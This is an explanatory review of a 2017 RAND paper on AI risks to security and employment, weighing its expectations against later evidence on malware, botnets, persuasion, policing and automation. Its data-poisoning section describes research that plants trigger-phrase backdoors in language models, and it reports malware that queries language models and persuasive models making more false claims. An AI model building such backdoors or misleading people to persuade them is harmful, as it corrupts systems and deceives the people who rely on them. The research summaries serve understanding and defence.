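# Osoba and Welser's 2017 RAND paper on AI risks to security and work, and how its expectations have fared

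## What the paper is and how its expectations were produced

*The Risks of Artificial Intelligence to Security and the Future of Work* is a policy paper of about 20 pages by Osonde Osoba and William Welser IV, dated December 6, 2017. They consider how the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) could weaken national and domestic security and change the demand for human labor. RAND published the paper as PE-237 in Perspectives, its series of short expert commentaries on current policy questions, and also issued it in Arabic as *مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي على الأمن ومستقبل العمل*. RAND (2026) describes itself as a nonprofit research organization, and its clients have included NASA and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

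Most of the paper's claims about the future describe what may or could happen. Osoba and Welser give few dates and no probabilities, so anyone comparing the claims with later events needs to know how the two reached each claim and how firmly they held it.

In 2017 Osoba was an engineer at RAND and a professor at its graduate school, where he worked on the uses of algorithms and their consequences for policy. Welser, a former Air Force officer, directed RAND's Engineering and Applied Sciences department. The department had 350 research staff, according to *Merging Human Insight With Technological Foresight* (2018), a press release from ReD Associates, the consulting firm that hired him three months after the paper came out. Earlier that year, they had written a RAND report on bias and error in algorithms, with criminal justice as its main case. In the new paper, they considered which other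 parts of society algorithms would affect, a question the earlier report had left open.

RAND's Center for Global Risk and Security, which studies systemic threats to global security, sponsored the work with RAND Ventures, which uses donations to fund research on long-range and often controversial subjects. The money came from gifts and RAND's operating income. Ian Goodfellow, who led the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks (a technique for producing realistic synthetic images), commented on the whole draft, as did John Davis, who had written on privacy with Osoba. Lynn Karoly, who co-wrote a 2004 RAND study on the future of work, commented on the employment section.

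### Artificial agents and AI

Osoba and Welser prefer the term "artificial agent" to "AI", and they use it for any device or decision aid that relies on automated, data-driven or learning procedures. Their examples include the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, the recommendation engines of websites, and Watson, IBM's question-answering system. They also include traffic cameras, though they grant that such devices have hardly any intelligence.

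The working group that met at RAND defined AI more narrowly, as a non-biological, autonomous learning system. A camera that photographs every car that runs a red light is an artificial agent, but it doesn't meet this definition because it doesn't learn. Elsewhere, Osoba and Welser describe AI as automation that can also learn and adapt. This lets them draw on decades of research about factory robots and cash machines when they discuss work.

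The difference between the definitions affects what counts as evidence. A court's use of a fixed scoring formula is relevant to a claim about artificial agents, but may not be to a claim about systems that learn.

### From a brainstorm to two topics

Osoba and Welser wanted to get past the hype around AI and thought a mixed group would do this better than a panel of specialists. They recruited RAND colleagues from economics, psychology, political science, engineering, mathematics, neuroscience, anthropology and design, and also looked for variety in gender, ethnicity and race. They limited the amount of deep technical AI knowledge in the group, hoping to draw ideas from neighboring subjects.

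Work on the paper began with a structured brainstorm, in which participants thought alone, talked in small groups and then debated all together. They first described AI in fewer than five words. Their answers touched on automation, speed, self-learning, thought and sentience. The group sorted these answers into clusters, which it used to define AI.

Participants then proposed near-term and distant uses of AI that would affect individuals and society. An artist, Sophia Liang, drew the results on a single sheet, including self-driving cars, smart cities, guard robots, insurance, space exploration and lobbyists. After discussing the opportunities and risks, the participants listed subjects that they had passed over and now thought equally relevant. These included governance, dispute resolution and the media. Liang's sheet also lists employment among them, which became the subject of the longer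 part of the finished paper.

Osoba and Welser then split the participants into four subgroups for a futures exercise. Each subgroup imagined a different world from a two-by-two matrix, a common scenario-planning device that combines two uncertainties to produce four worlds. The subgroups reached different conclusions, but all of them named security, employment, decision-making and health as areas where people would apply AI. Osoba and Welser took this agreement as a sign that the four areas were obvious.

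Osoba and Welser then chose to focus on security and employment, which they believed raised more pressing concerns for governments and the public, and set aside health and decision-making. For national security, they convened another small panel of colleagues who knew political science and defense analysis well. That panel also identified dispute mediation, advanced surveillance and cybersecurity as potentially transformative uses of AI. Osoba and Welser say they will not explore these three, but they later discuss both cyberattacks and surveillance.

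The last step was a literature review. Osoba and Welser give no criteria for choosing sources. Their evidence is uneven and includes both academic work in economics, law and computer science and articles from *WIRED*, *The Economist* and *The Washington Post*.

### What such an exercise can support

This kind of procedure can show which worries recur when informed people from several fields think about the same technology. Using four imagined futures strengthens the result a little, because a concern that appears in all four does not depend on which one happens. But the subgroups were far from independent. Their members all worked for one institution with a long history in defense research, and they had just spent a session building a shared list of applications, so their agreement that security matters is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers would be.

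Nothing in the procedure measures how likely a harm is, when it would come or how large it would be. Osoba and Welser acknowledge that the scenarios it produced are not equally important in likelihood or magnitude, but they only pick two broad areas and do not rank the scenarios within them. Limiting technical expertise also made the harms harder to estimate. An anthropologist may see a consequence that an engineer misses, but is badly placed to judge how fast a technique will improve, and the paper is weakest on timing. Goodfellow's comments may have made up for some of the missing expertise.

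Osoba and Welser acknowledge that "our historical track record on forecasting susceptible jobs has been pretty abysmal." One of their examples is Frank Levy and Richard Murnane's argument, around 2004, that driverless vehicles were not feasible; by 2017 Uber, Google and Tesla were developing them. They give Paul Armer as a more successful example. In a 1966 RAND report for a national commission on automation, Armer foresaw disputes over privacy and the need for workers to retrain continually. Osoba and Welser admire his foresight but note that his predictions about employment were much more general than his others. That observation also applies to their own paper, and it matters because fewer events can contradict a general prediction.

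### Early reception and contemporary reports

Herold (2017), in *If the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Work is Unclear*, published in the trade newspaper *Education Week* on December 7, described the paper as "smart people distilling the ideas of other smart people" and said that it was not original research. He considered only the part about work, looking for guidance for schools, and found plenty of reason to worry but much less guidance on what to do. He made an exception for the framework for judging which occupations are easiest to automate, which he called new and thought could help schools.

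Most of the paper reports other people's findings. Osoba and Welser developed the framework themselves, though it refines earlier work by economists and borrows from RAND research on how professionals handle surprises. They offer no data to test it.

Two other reports of the period took narrower subjects. In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, published by the Belfer Center at Harvard's Kennedy School in July 2017, Greg Allen and Taniel Chan drew lessons for AI policy from the history of nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology, whereas Osoba and Welser started from a brainstorm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) also started from a meeting, a two-day workshop in Oxford with participants from OpenAI, DeepMind and several universities. It considered only deliberate misuse that was already possible or plausible within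 five years, and it left out threats arising from mass unemployment. The time limit makes its expectations easier to check than those of the RAND paper, which also covers accidents, misplaced trust and the loss of work.

### Four kinds of statement

Osoba and Welser describe the world of 2017, suggest what could happen under certain conditions, rank occupations and make recommendations. Different evidence would confirm or contradict each kind of claim.

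Their descriptions can be fact-checked. They report, for instance, that the video-rental chain Blockbuster employed more than 60,000 people before its collapse, while Netflix served its customers with about 3,500 in late 2016. Staffing records can confirm or refute these figures, regardless of what happened after 2017. The explanation for the difference is more doubtful. Osoba and Welser credit Netflix's use of AI together with existing information infrastructure, but a company that sends films over the internet needs no shop assistants, whether or not software recommends the films. The figures could be accurate and still poorly illustrate what AI does to employment.

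Much of the material on security consists of conditional possibilities, usually marked by "may" or "could". For example, an adversary could learn to feed a surveillance system false information and so turn it into an unwitting double agent. This is a form of data poisoning, the corruption of the data from which an AI system learns. A single well-documented attack would show that this is possible, but not that such attacks are common or damaging. Treating one incident as proof of a major threat credits Osoba and Welser with more than they claimed.

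The absence of attacks is harder to interpret. A decade without attacks cannot refute a claim that gives no date. But if attackers had the means and the motive for years and still used other methods, that would be a reason against making the danger a priority. Evidence that defenders can reliably block the attack would be a stronger reason. It also matters whether AI made any difference, because spies and propagandists managed without it for a long time.

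In a few sentences, Osoba and Welser predict what will happen rather than what could happen. They have no doubt, for example, that the role of algorithms in daily life will grow. That forecast was almost certain to come true because they didn't specify when or by how much, so its success is weak evidence of foresight.

The ranking of occupations needs a different test because it is a claim about order. It rests on two factors, chaos and response time. Chaos is how many different and complex situations a worker must handle and how often the worker must switch between them. Response time is how quickly the worker must typically act. An accountant, with little chaos and long response times, should be easier to automate than a teacher. If AI takes over a larger share of accounting than of teaching, the ranking gains support, and if the reverse happens it loses some. The total number of jobs lost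 in the economy doesn't test the ranking, because it doesn't show which occupations were automated more.

Even comparing occupations takes some care, because Osoba and Welser rank them by how easily machines could do the work, and employers may leave work that machines could easily do to people because of cost, law or customers' wishes. Researchers often measure exposure instead, meaning how much of an occupation's work a technology could do or assist. Exposure data give the ranking only partial support, since a highly exposed accountant may keep the same job and use better tools.

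Recommendations cannot come true or prove false. Osoba and Welser advise, for example, keeping a human in the loop to help oversee automated systems where an application demands high assurance or accountability. Whether governments did this is a matter of record, but adoption would show only that they found the idea acceptable, not that it was wise, and a law that matches the advice doesn't prove that its drafters had read the paper. Results are better evidence. The advice was sound if human reviewers caught errors that would otherwise have done harm, and at best incomplete if they approved whatever the machine proposed. Osoba and Welser had reason to fear the second outcome, since one of the dangers they describe is automation bias, the human tendency to trust a machine's output more than its error rate warrants.

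## How AI was expected to threaten security, and what happened

### Malware and botnets

Osoba and Welser set cybersecurity aside, but they argue that AI could make malicious software more dangerous. They start from two well-known attacks. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. It could recognize the equipment its makers wanted to sabotage and act without further instructions. Mirai, which appeared in 2016, took over cameras, routers and other household devices, mostly by trying factory-set passwords. Its operators used the resulting botnet, a large set of hijacked machines under one attacker's command, to flood websites and other targets with traffic. This is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack.

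Neither program learned anything. Osoba and Welser consider what more intelligent malware could do, but they say malware has to be small to escape detection, which leaves little room for clever decision-making. They suggest that attackers could get around this with a swarm of simple programs that together behave in more complex ways than any one of them could.

By 2025 attackers had found another way around it, which was to keep the malicious program small and have it query a large language model running on someone else's computers. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTSTEAL, a program that a hacking group backed by the Russian government used against Ukraine. Disguised as an image generator, it prompted a model with 32 billion parameters to write commands for collecting documents, ran whatever the model returned and sent the results to the attackers. A model of that size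 takes up tens of gigabytes, far too much to hide in malware. Google's analysts had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

Malware that relies on a remote model can lose access if the model's provider cuts it off. Google cut off the developer of PROMPTFLUX, a program meant to have Google's Gemini model rewrite its code every hour so that antivirus software would not recognize it. PROMPTFLUX was still in testing and could not yet break into a network. Most malware of this kind seems to be at a similar stage. Palo Alto Networks' *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) covers 405 samples with some connection to AI, only 12 of which were found on the customer machines the company monitors. Most of the rest were demonstrations, security tests or researchers' submissions.

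Some botnets now use language models too. Joe Security's August 2026 analysis, *ToxNetV2*, examines one in which ordinary bots look for new victims and carry out attacks, while a controller sends information about the network to a language model and receives recommendations. The operator has to approve the more consequential ones. Arghire (2026), in *New x47.c Windows Botnet Weaponizes xAI Grok, AI API Draining*, reported on another botnet, which uses the Grok model to choose among predefined actions for staying on infected machines. ToxNetV2's individual bots are simple, like those in Osoba and Welser's swarm, but its intelligence comes from one large model at the center rather than from the bots' interaction.

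A bigger change became public in November 2026, when Google described what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. The system, which Google named exploit_agent, compares widely used software before and after a security update to infer which flaw the update fixed (Otto 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). It then writes an attack for that flaw and launches it at computers whose owners haven't yet installed the update. Google attributed the operation to Russian speakers because of comments in the code, but named no group or government.

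Stolen data on the attackers' server suggests that some of the intrusions succeeded, but Google didn't disclose how many, according to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026). The system left recognizable traces, and some AI-written attacks failed. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told Matthews that attackers still mostly go after "known, unfixed issues, just with much greater speed and scale."

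In 2017, Osoba and Welser were thinking about cleverer malware, but so far AI has mainly shortened the time defenders have to install a fix. New flaws are also becoming more of a problem. Otto reports that Google counted 22 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. The count doesn't show how many of them attackers found with AI.

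Mirai's descendants have launched much larger attacks than the original botnet, whose largest reached about one terabit per second. In November 2025, a descendant known as Aisuru/Kimwolf launched a 35-second attack that peaked at 31.4 terabits per second, according to The Hacker News (2026). Cloudflare (2026), a company that shields websites from such attacks, reported for the third quarter of 2026 that the Mirai family accounted for 46.5% of the attack traffic it blocked, measured in bytes. It is unclear whether this figure covers the whole quarter or only August, the peak month. The share was large in either case, since August's Mirai traffic alone made up 21% of the quarter's total.

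There is little sign that AI drove this growth, and the Kimwolf botnet did not need machine learning to spread or make money. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* describes how it grew to more than two million devices, many of them cheap TV boxes that accepted commands without a password. Some came from the factory with software that rented out the owner's internet connection through residential proxy networks. Kimwolf's operators used those networks to reach devices that a home router would normally have shielded, then sold the use of the botnet to others.

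Akamai (2026), another internet security company, is the only source that credits AI. It mentions "AI-driven automation" in Mirai's descendants in a single line and offers no evidence. Security Affairs' *TuxBot v3* describes a better-documented case, a botnet written largely with AI that shares infrastructure with Aisuru's tools. But the AI also introduced most of the bugs, and the system for breaking into new devices didn't work. The analysts who found the botnet repaired other broken parts with a few requests to a language model, so such faults may not hold attackers back for long.

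Police action has not ended the problem either. In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, which together had hijacked more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Cloudflare links the operation to a fall in attacks above one terabit per second, from 805 in the second quarter to 251 in the third. The link is doubtful, because such attacks had increased more than sixfold in the second quarter, right after the operation, according to Cloudflare's report on the first half of the year.

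### Data poisoning

Data poisoning could produce Osoba and Welser's "unwitting automated double agent". For example, an intelligence agency might train a surveillance system to notice suspicious activity and keep updating it with new observations. An adversary who understands how the system learns could stage harmless-looking examples of the activity until the system stops reporting it. This would be worse than an outright failure because the agency would go on trusting the system.

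Experiments from 2012 to 2017 supported the general idea. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, added a single carefully chosen example to the training data of a program that learned to tell handwritten digits apart, which raised its error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a road-sign classifier that worked normally until someone put a small sticker on a stop sign, which it then classified as a speed limit sign. This hidden response to a trigger is called a backdoor, and it is closer to the double agent because ordinary tests don't reveal it. Other researchers of the period exploited a different weakness. They caused errors in image classifiers by altering the pictures shown to them after training, which left the system itself intact.

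Many researchers long assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of a model's training data to poison it, which would make large models hard to poison. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that a successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

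One hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 did at every model size. The largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data. An attacker could write that many in an afternoon, but getting them into a company's training data is harder. Making a model produce gibberish is also much simpler than making a surveillance system overlook certain things. The study left open whether the result holds for much larger models or persists after companies' later safety training.

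Real cases don't match the surveillance scenario closely. In 2016 Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages within a day of its release, partly by exploiting its ability to learn from conversations, but Microsoft noticed at once. The Pravda network may be a more deliberate attempt. This group of websites republishes Russian propaganda in enormous quantities, perhaps so that AI models will absorb it. The monitoring company NewsGuard reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in a third of its tests. But Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, found false claims in only 5% of responses, and thought that chatbots cited the network mainly where better sources were missing.

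There is no publicly known case of an adversary secretly manipulating an intelligence system through its training data. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agency that discovered such an attack would have good reason to keep it secret.

### Political influence

In politics, Osoba and Welser were concerned with how AI could affect what people see and whom they meet online. Software could choose a different message for each voter. It could also select news that fits a reader's existing views, producing what the activist Eli Pariser called a filter bubble in 2011. Software that recommends contacts or groups could connect like-minded people, including extremists, who would otherwise never have found one another.

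Experiments since then give stronger evidence that AI can persuade people than that it does so by tailoring messages to them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion With Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. They compared agreement with a political statement between people a model had tried to persuade and a control group. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than one percentage point to this difference on average. Extra training for persuasion and instructions to fill the conversation with facts had much larger effects. The most persuasive models also made more false claims.

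The participants were paid to take part, which gave them a reason to continue that ordinary voters would not have. Lin and colleagues (2025) studied a setting closer to a real election in *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues*, testing conversations about the candidates before the 2024 American vote. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points toward her on a 100-point scale. The researchers had arranged the conversations and measured stated preferences shortly afterward, and few people changed sides.

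Evidence on filter bubbles is mixed. During the 2020 American campaign, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. Users spent less time on the platforms but became no less polarized (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, 2023). *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026) may explain part of that result. For seven weeks in 2023, Gauthier and colleagues assigned about 5,000 American users of X to a feed with or without the algorithm. Switching the algorithm on moved users' opinions on several issues in a conservative direction, but switching it off had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off. Neither change affected how much users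 disliked the other party.

Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to make posts hostile to political opponents more or less prominent in people's X feeds. Over ten days, showing fewer of these posts made people about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale, and showing more made people colder by a similar amount. So a feed can increase polarization, but the experiments don't show that it does so by creating a filter bubble that hides opposing views.

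The evidence is more direct for software that connects like-minded people. In 2020 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on an internal Facebook presentation from 2016, according to which the company's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of the times people joined extremist groups. Some of those people would presumably have found the groups anyway, but this was already happening before Osoba and Welser wrote their paper, and it did not depend on a hostile government.

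Governments do use AI in influence operations. Matthews reports that Google found state-backed groups using it to invent online identities and produce political content. In May 2024 OpenAI described five operations that had used its models, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and said that none had gained a substantially larger audience as a result. Producing more propaganda is easier than getting undecided voters to read it. Eady and colleagues (2023) studied the Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016 and found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and that most of them were already strongly Republican. They found no measurable relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The campaign relied on human writers, so the study doesn't rule out larger effects from persuasive chatbots. But no one has yet shown that an AI influence operation changed the result of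 a national election.

### State power at home

Much of what Osoba and Welser described about governments using AI on their own citizens had already begun, so their discussion of surveillance and predictive policing is better read as a warning about where these practices might lead.

Police departments used predictive software to choose which streets to patrol or which people to watch. There was little evidence even then that it worked. *Predictions Put Into Practice*, a 2016 RAND study by Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, evaluated a list of people whom Chicago's police considered likely to be involved in shootings. It found that being on the list did not change a person's chance of becoming a victim, but was associated with a higher chance of arrest for a shooting. Chicago abandoned the list in 2019, and Los Angeles stopped using the best-known street-level program, PredPol, in 2020.

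Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited using profiling or personality traits alone to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The act also limits police use of live facial recognition in public to a few purposes, such as finding missing people and preventing terrorist attacks. Elsewhere, surveillance has expanded. London's Metropolitan Police, for instance, was only testing live facial recognition in 2017 and now uses it regularly.

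The period's best-known dispute over algorithmic bias was about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation by the news organization ProPublica, examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that the scores were fair because Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

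Both findings can be correct. Suppose there are two groups of 100 defendants, and 50 people reoffend in the first group and 20 in the second. A tool flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, 20 of them wrongly, which is 40% of the 50 who don't reoffend. In the second it flags 20 people, eight of them wrongly, which is 10% of the 80 who don't reoffend. Chouldechova proved in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that an imperfect tool can't equalize all three of these rates when the groups reoffend at different rates. A better formula alone therefore can't settle the dispute. Someone has to decide which kind of unfairness matters more and whether arrest records measure crime equally well in both groups.

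American courts have mostly left such tools in place. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores as long as the scores do not determine the sentence and come with written warnings about their limits.

Police robots have spread more slowly than the public debate about them. In July 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb attached to a remote-controlled robot. A person made the decision and steered the robot, so the case is of little use for judging AI. San Francisco's governing board voted in 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme circumstances, then reversed itself a week later after protests. Militaries have gone much further with automated weapons. *The Science Diplomat* reported that governments meeting in Geneva on November 21, 2026, agreed to start drafting international rules for these weapons but left open whether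 the rules would be binding.

The most speculative idea in this part of the paper is that software could run a company and so gain some of a person's legal powers, such as owning property and signing contracts. Legal scholars had argued that American company law might already allow this if the human founders of a limited liability company withdrew and left a program in control. A 2021 Wyoming law lets software manage certain companies, though people still set them up and belong to them. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024, by contrast, passed laws against recognizing AI as a legal person.

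## Which jobs AI was expected to take, and what the labor data show

Osoba and Welser begin their discussion of employment by saying that a labor market both supplies people to do productive work and distributes income by paying them. Automation can weaken the distribution of income even when the work gets done. A warehouse that replaces half its staff with machines may ship as many goods as before, but it pays half as many people. This is why some economists and executives were already calling for a basic income.

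In 2017 there were signs that this weakening had begun. The share of national income going to workers rather than owners of capital had been falling for years. One explanation was the growth of "superstar" firms, which earn a lot with few workers. As these firms grow, labor's share can fall even if no firm cuts wages. Suppose one firm pays 70% of its income to workers, and another with the same income pays 40%. Labor's share across the two is 55%. If the second firm's income triples and it still pays out 40%, the combined share drops to 47.5%.

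Osoba and Welser feared that AI would add to this concentration, because only companies with large datasets and highly skilled staff could afford to develop it. Labor's share has continued to fall, and in the third quarter of 2025 it was 53.8% in the American nonfarm business sector, the lowest since Bureau of Labor Statistics records began in 1947. But the decline started long before modern AI, and no one has established how much AI has contributed. Using AI has also become much cheaper than developing it, since a small firm can now rent a leading model for a monthly fee.

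Economists had also noticed a pattern called job polarization. Recessions destroyed many routine jobs in the middle of the wage scale, such as factory work, and these were slow to return. Jobs at the bottom, such as cleaning, and at the top, such as software engineering, held up better.

Technology was also creating work. Uber, TaskRabbit and Amazon's Mechanical Turk made it cheap to hire someone for a single ride or a few minutes of answering questions. Osoba and Welser counted this "microwork" as a new opportunity, though they noted concerns about the workers' status and benefits. Some of this work now faces automation. Since 2025, Uber has sent driverless Waymo cars to some customers in Austin and Atlanta.

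Osoba and Welser were less sure about deskilling, the loss of a human skill because a machine now does the task. They expected fewer people to learn a skill as demand for it fell. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, found signs of a faster process. Four Polish clinics had introduced software that points out possible growths during colonoscopies, but their doctors still performed some examinations without it. In unassisted examinations, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after. The doctors were experienced, so they seem to have lost a skill they already had. However, the researchers didn't assign patients at random, and differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of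 the drop.

### 47% or 9%

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within "a decade or two". They started with a workshop in Oxford, where machine-learning researchers helped them judge whether computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks of an occupation. They kept the 70 occupations they were most confident about.

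They then described every occupation with nine variables from O*NET, a US government database of what jobs involve. The variables covered abilities that machines lacked, such as dexterity, originality and persuasion. A statistical model learned how these variables related to the 70 judgments and gave each of 702 occupations a score, *f*. The formula 1/(1 + e^−f) turned the score into a probability, so a score of 0 meant 50% and a score of 3 meant about 95%. Occupations at 70% or more counted as high-risk.

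Frey and Osborne tested the model by training it on half of the 70 judgments and having it predict the rest. It scored 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. That score shows that the judgments were consistent, but not that they were right. The model disagreed with some of them. The workshop had classed waiters as impossible to automate, but the model gave them a 94% probability of being automatable. Frey and Osborne assumed that such differences mostly corrected mistaken judgments. They said they were estimating what technology could do, and they did not try to predict how many jobs employers would automate.

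Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that people in the same occupation often do different tasks. They linked Frey and Osborne's probabilities to a survey in which workers described what they did at work, then estimated a new probability for each worker. By this estimate, only 9% of American workers were at high risk. Across 21 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the share also averaged 9%, and it ranged from 6% in South Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria.

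Bookkeeping clerks show why the estimates differ so much. Frey and Osborne gave them a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of them did their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople had a 92% probability, but only 4% of them worked without either.

The number of workers counted as high risk also depends on the 70% threshold. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers and a 72% probability of automation. If that probability is applied to the whole occupation, all 100 are at high risk. If the workers' own probabilities are instead spread evenly from 52% to 92%, the average is still 72%, but only 55 workers are above the threshold. The other 45 could still lose a large part of their work to machines.

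Osoba and Welser thought the task-based analysis might be more accurate. It is certainly more detailed, but it isn't independent evidence about technology, because it relies on the same 70 judgments. The model also used workers' gender and income, which have no direct effect on what a machine can do. A later OECD study by Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, put the high-risk share at 14% across 32 countries. RAND researchers also turned to tasks, comparing about 18,000 task descriptions to find out how technology had affected occupations, as described in RAND's *Rage Against the Machine?*

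### Why the forecasts were so poor

The record of predictions about technology and jobs, which Osoba and Welser called "pretty abysmal," goes back at least to the 16th century, when Elizabeth I reportedly refused to patent a machine because she feared for her subjects' jobs. England later started the Industrial Revolution, when demand for labor was so great that factories employed children. But later changes in hiring and wages have partly confirmed several methods of predicting which occupations software and robots would affect, according to Epoch AI's *Challenges in Predicting AI Automation*.

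Levy and Murnane were wrong about driverless cars. In 2004 they argued that turning left across oncoming traffic involved too many factors for anyone to write down the rules. Developers got around this by having software learn much of the task from data. By February 2026, Waymo was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. But Osoba and Welser treated the question as settled too early. Uber, one of their examples, gave up its self-driving program in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. The United States still had more than two million heavy-truck drivers in 2024, an occupation to which Frey and Osborne had given a 79% probability of automation.

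Paul Armer's more successful 1966 forecasts were most specific about how communications technology would affect banking, education and sales, and less specific about which jobs would disappear.

Osoba and Welser blame some of the failures on Moravec's paradox. People tend to think a task is hard for a machine if it takes them great concentration, as proving theorems or playing chess does, and to underestimate tasks that feel effortless, such as recognizing objects or coordinating hand and eye. The roboticist Hans Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape and AI as a slowly rising flood, with chess in the hills and hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the mountain peaks.

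The paradox still describes part of what AI can do. In December 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, and a proof-checking program confirmed the main result (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026). A month earlier, Kelly and colleagues published *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer both a question and close variants of it correctly and repeatedly. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already gotten wrong, so it is better for finding weaknesses than for measuring how common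 they are.

Osoba and Welser also listed creativity and social interaction among the tasks whose difficulty people underestimate. AI has advanced faster on these tasks. In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) cite an experiment in which people found ChatGPT's jokes at least as funny as human-written ones. In another, language models averaged 82% on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people, though passing such a test is still far from being able to calm an angry customer.

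Radiology shows how an occupation can survive even as machines get better at its main task, reading images. Osoba and Welser named it as an area where machines were increasingly able to do human work, and they were right about that task. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8% (Gommers and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026). Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the work of reading the images by 44%. Yet American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025. Radiologists also advise other doctors and perform procedures, and demand for scans has grown.

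### Chaos and response time

Osoba and Welser hoped their own framework would do better. It has two factors, chaos and response time, which combine in four ways. The table lists their examples next to Frey and Osborne's probabilities for the closest occupations.

| Example | Chaos | Response time | Frey and Osborne's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | Low | Long | 94% |
| Assembler | Low | Short | 97% |
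| Legal professional | High | Long | 3.5% for lawyers, 94% for paralegals |
| Teacher | High | Short | 0.4% for elementary school teachers |

The table is ordered from easiest to hardest to automate. The reasoning comes from automated planning, the branch of AI concerned with deciding what to do next and when to switch tasks. Three tasks can come in six orders, but ten can come in more than 3.6 million. A system for a chaotic job must handle many different tasks that arrive in an unpredictable order. A short response time makes this harder because the system has little time to plan.

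An accountant has relatively few kinds of task and often days to complete them, so the work is easy to plan. Osoba and Welser thought AI had neglected such jobs. Most automation had been in factories, where the work required simpler thinking, and had mainly affected people with less formal education. Osoba and Welser hoped the framework would help developers find the next opportunities.

Assemblers must act within seconds, which tires people but is rarely a problem for a robot that repeats the same movement. Engineers can also arrange a factory so that the robot almost never has to handle anything unexpected. Carmakers have automated this kind of work since the late 1950s with machines that follow fixed instructions.

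Teachers are at the other extreme, because a class can produce several unrelated problems at once and the teacher has to respond immediately. Herold took this as good news for schools and reported that surgeons, politicians and Navy SEALs belonged in the same group.

Osoba and Welser were unsure whether a more intelligent system could make good decisions in jobs that combine high chaos with long response times. Workers in these jobs have time to think, but their decisions often depend on unwritten social and cultural norms. The legal professional in the paper's diagram appears to belong in this group. That label is very broad, however, and covers both lawyers and paralegals, to whom Frey and Osborne gave very different probabilities of automation.

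Research by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, offers some evidence on both factors. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on mostly software-related tasks, then estimated the length of task each AI model could complete with a 50% success rate. This length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and reached roughly an hour in early 2025. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with a very wide margin of error.

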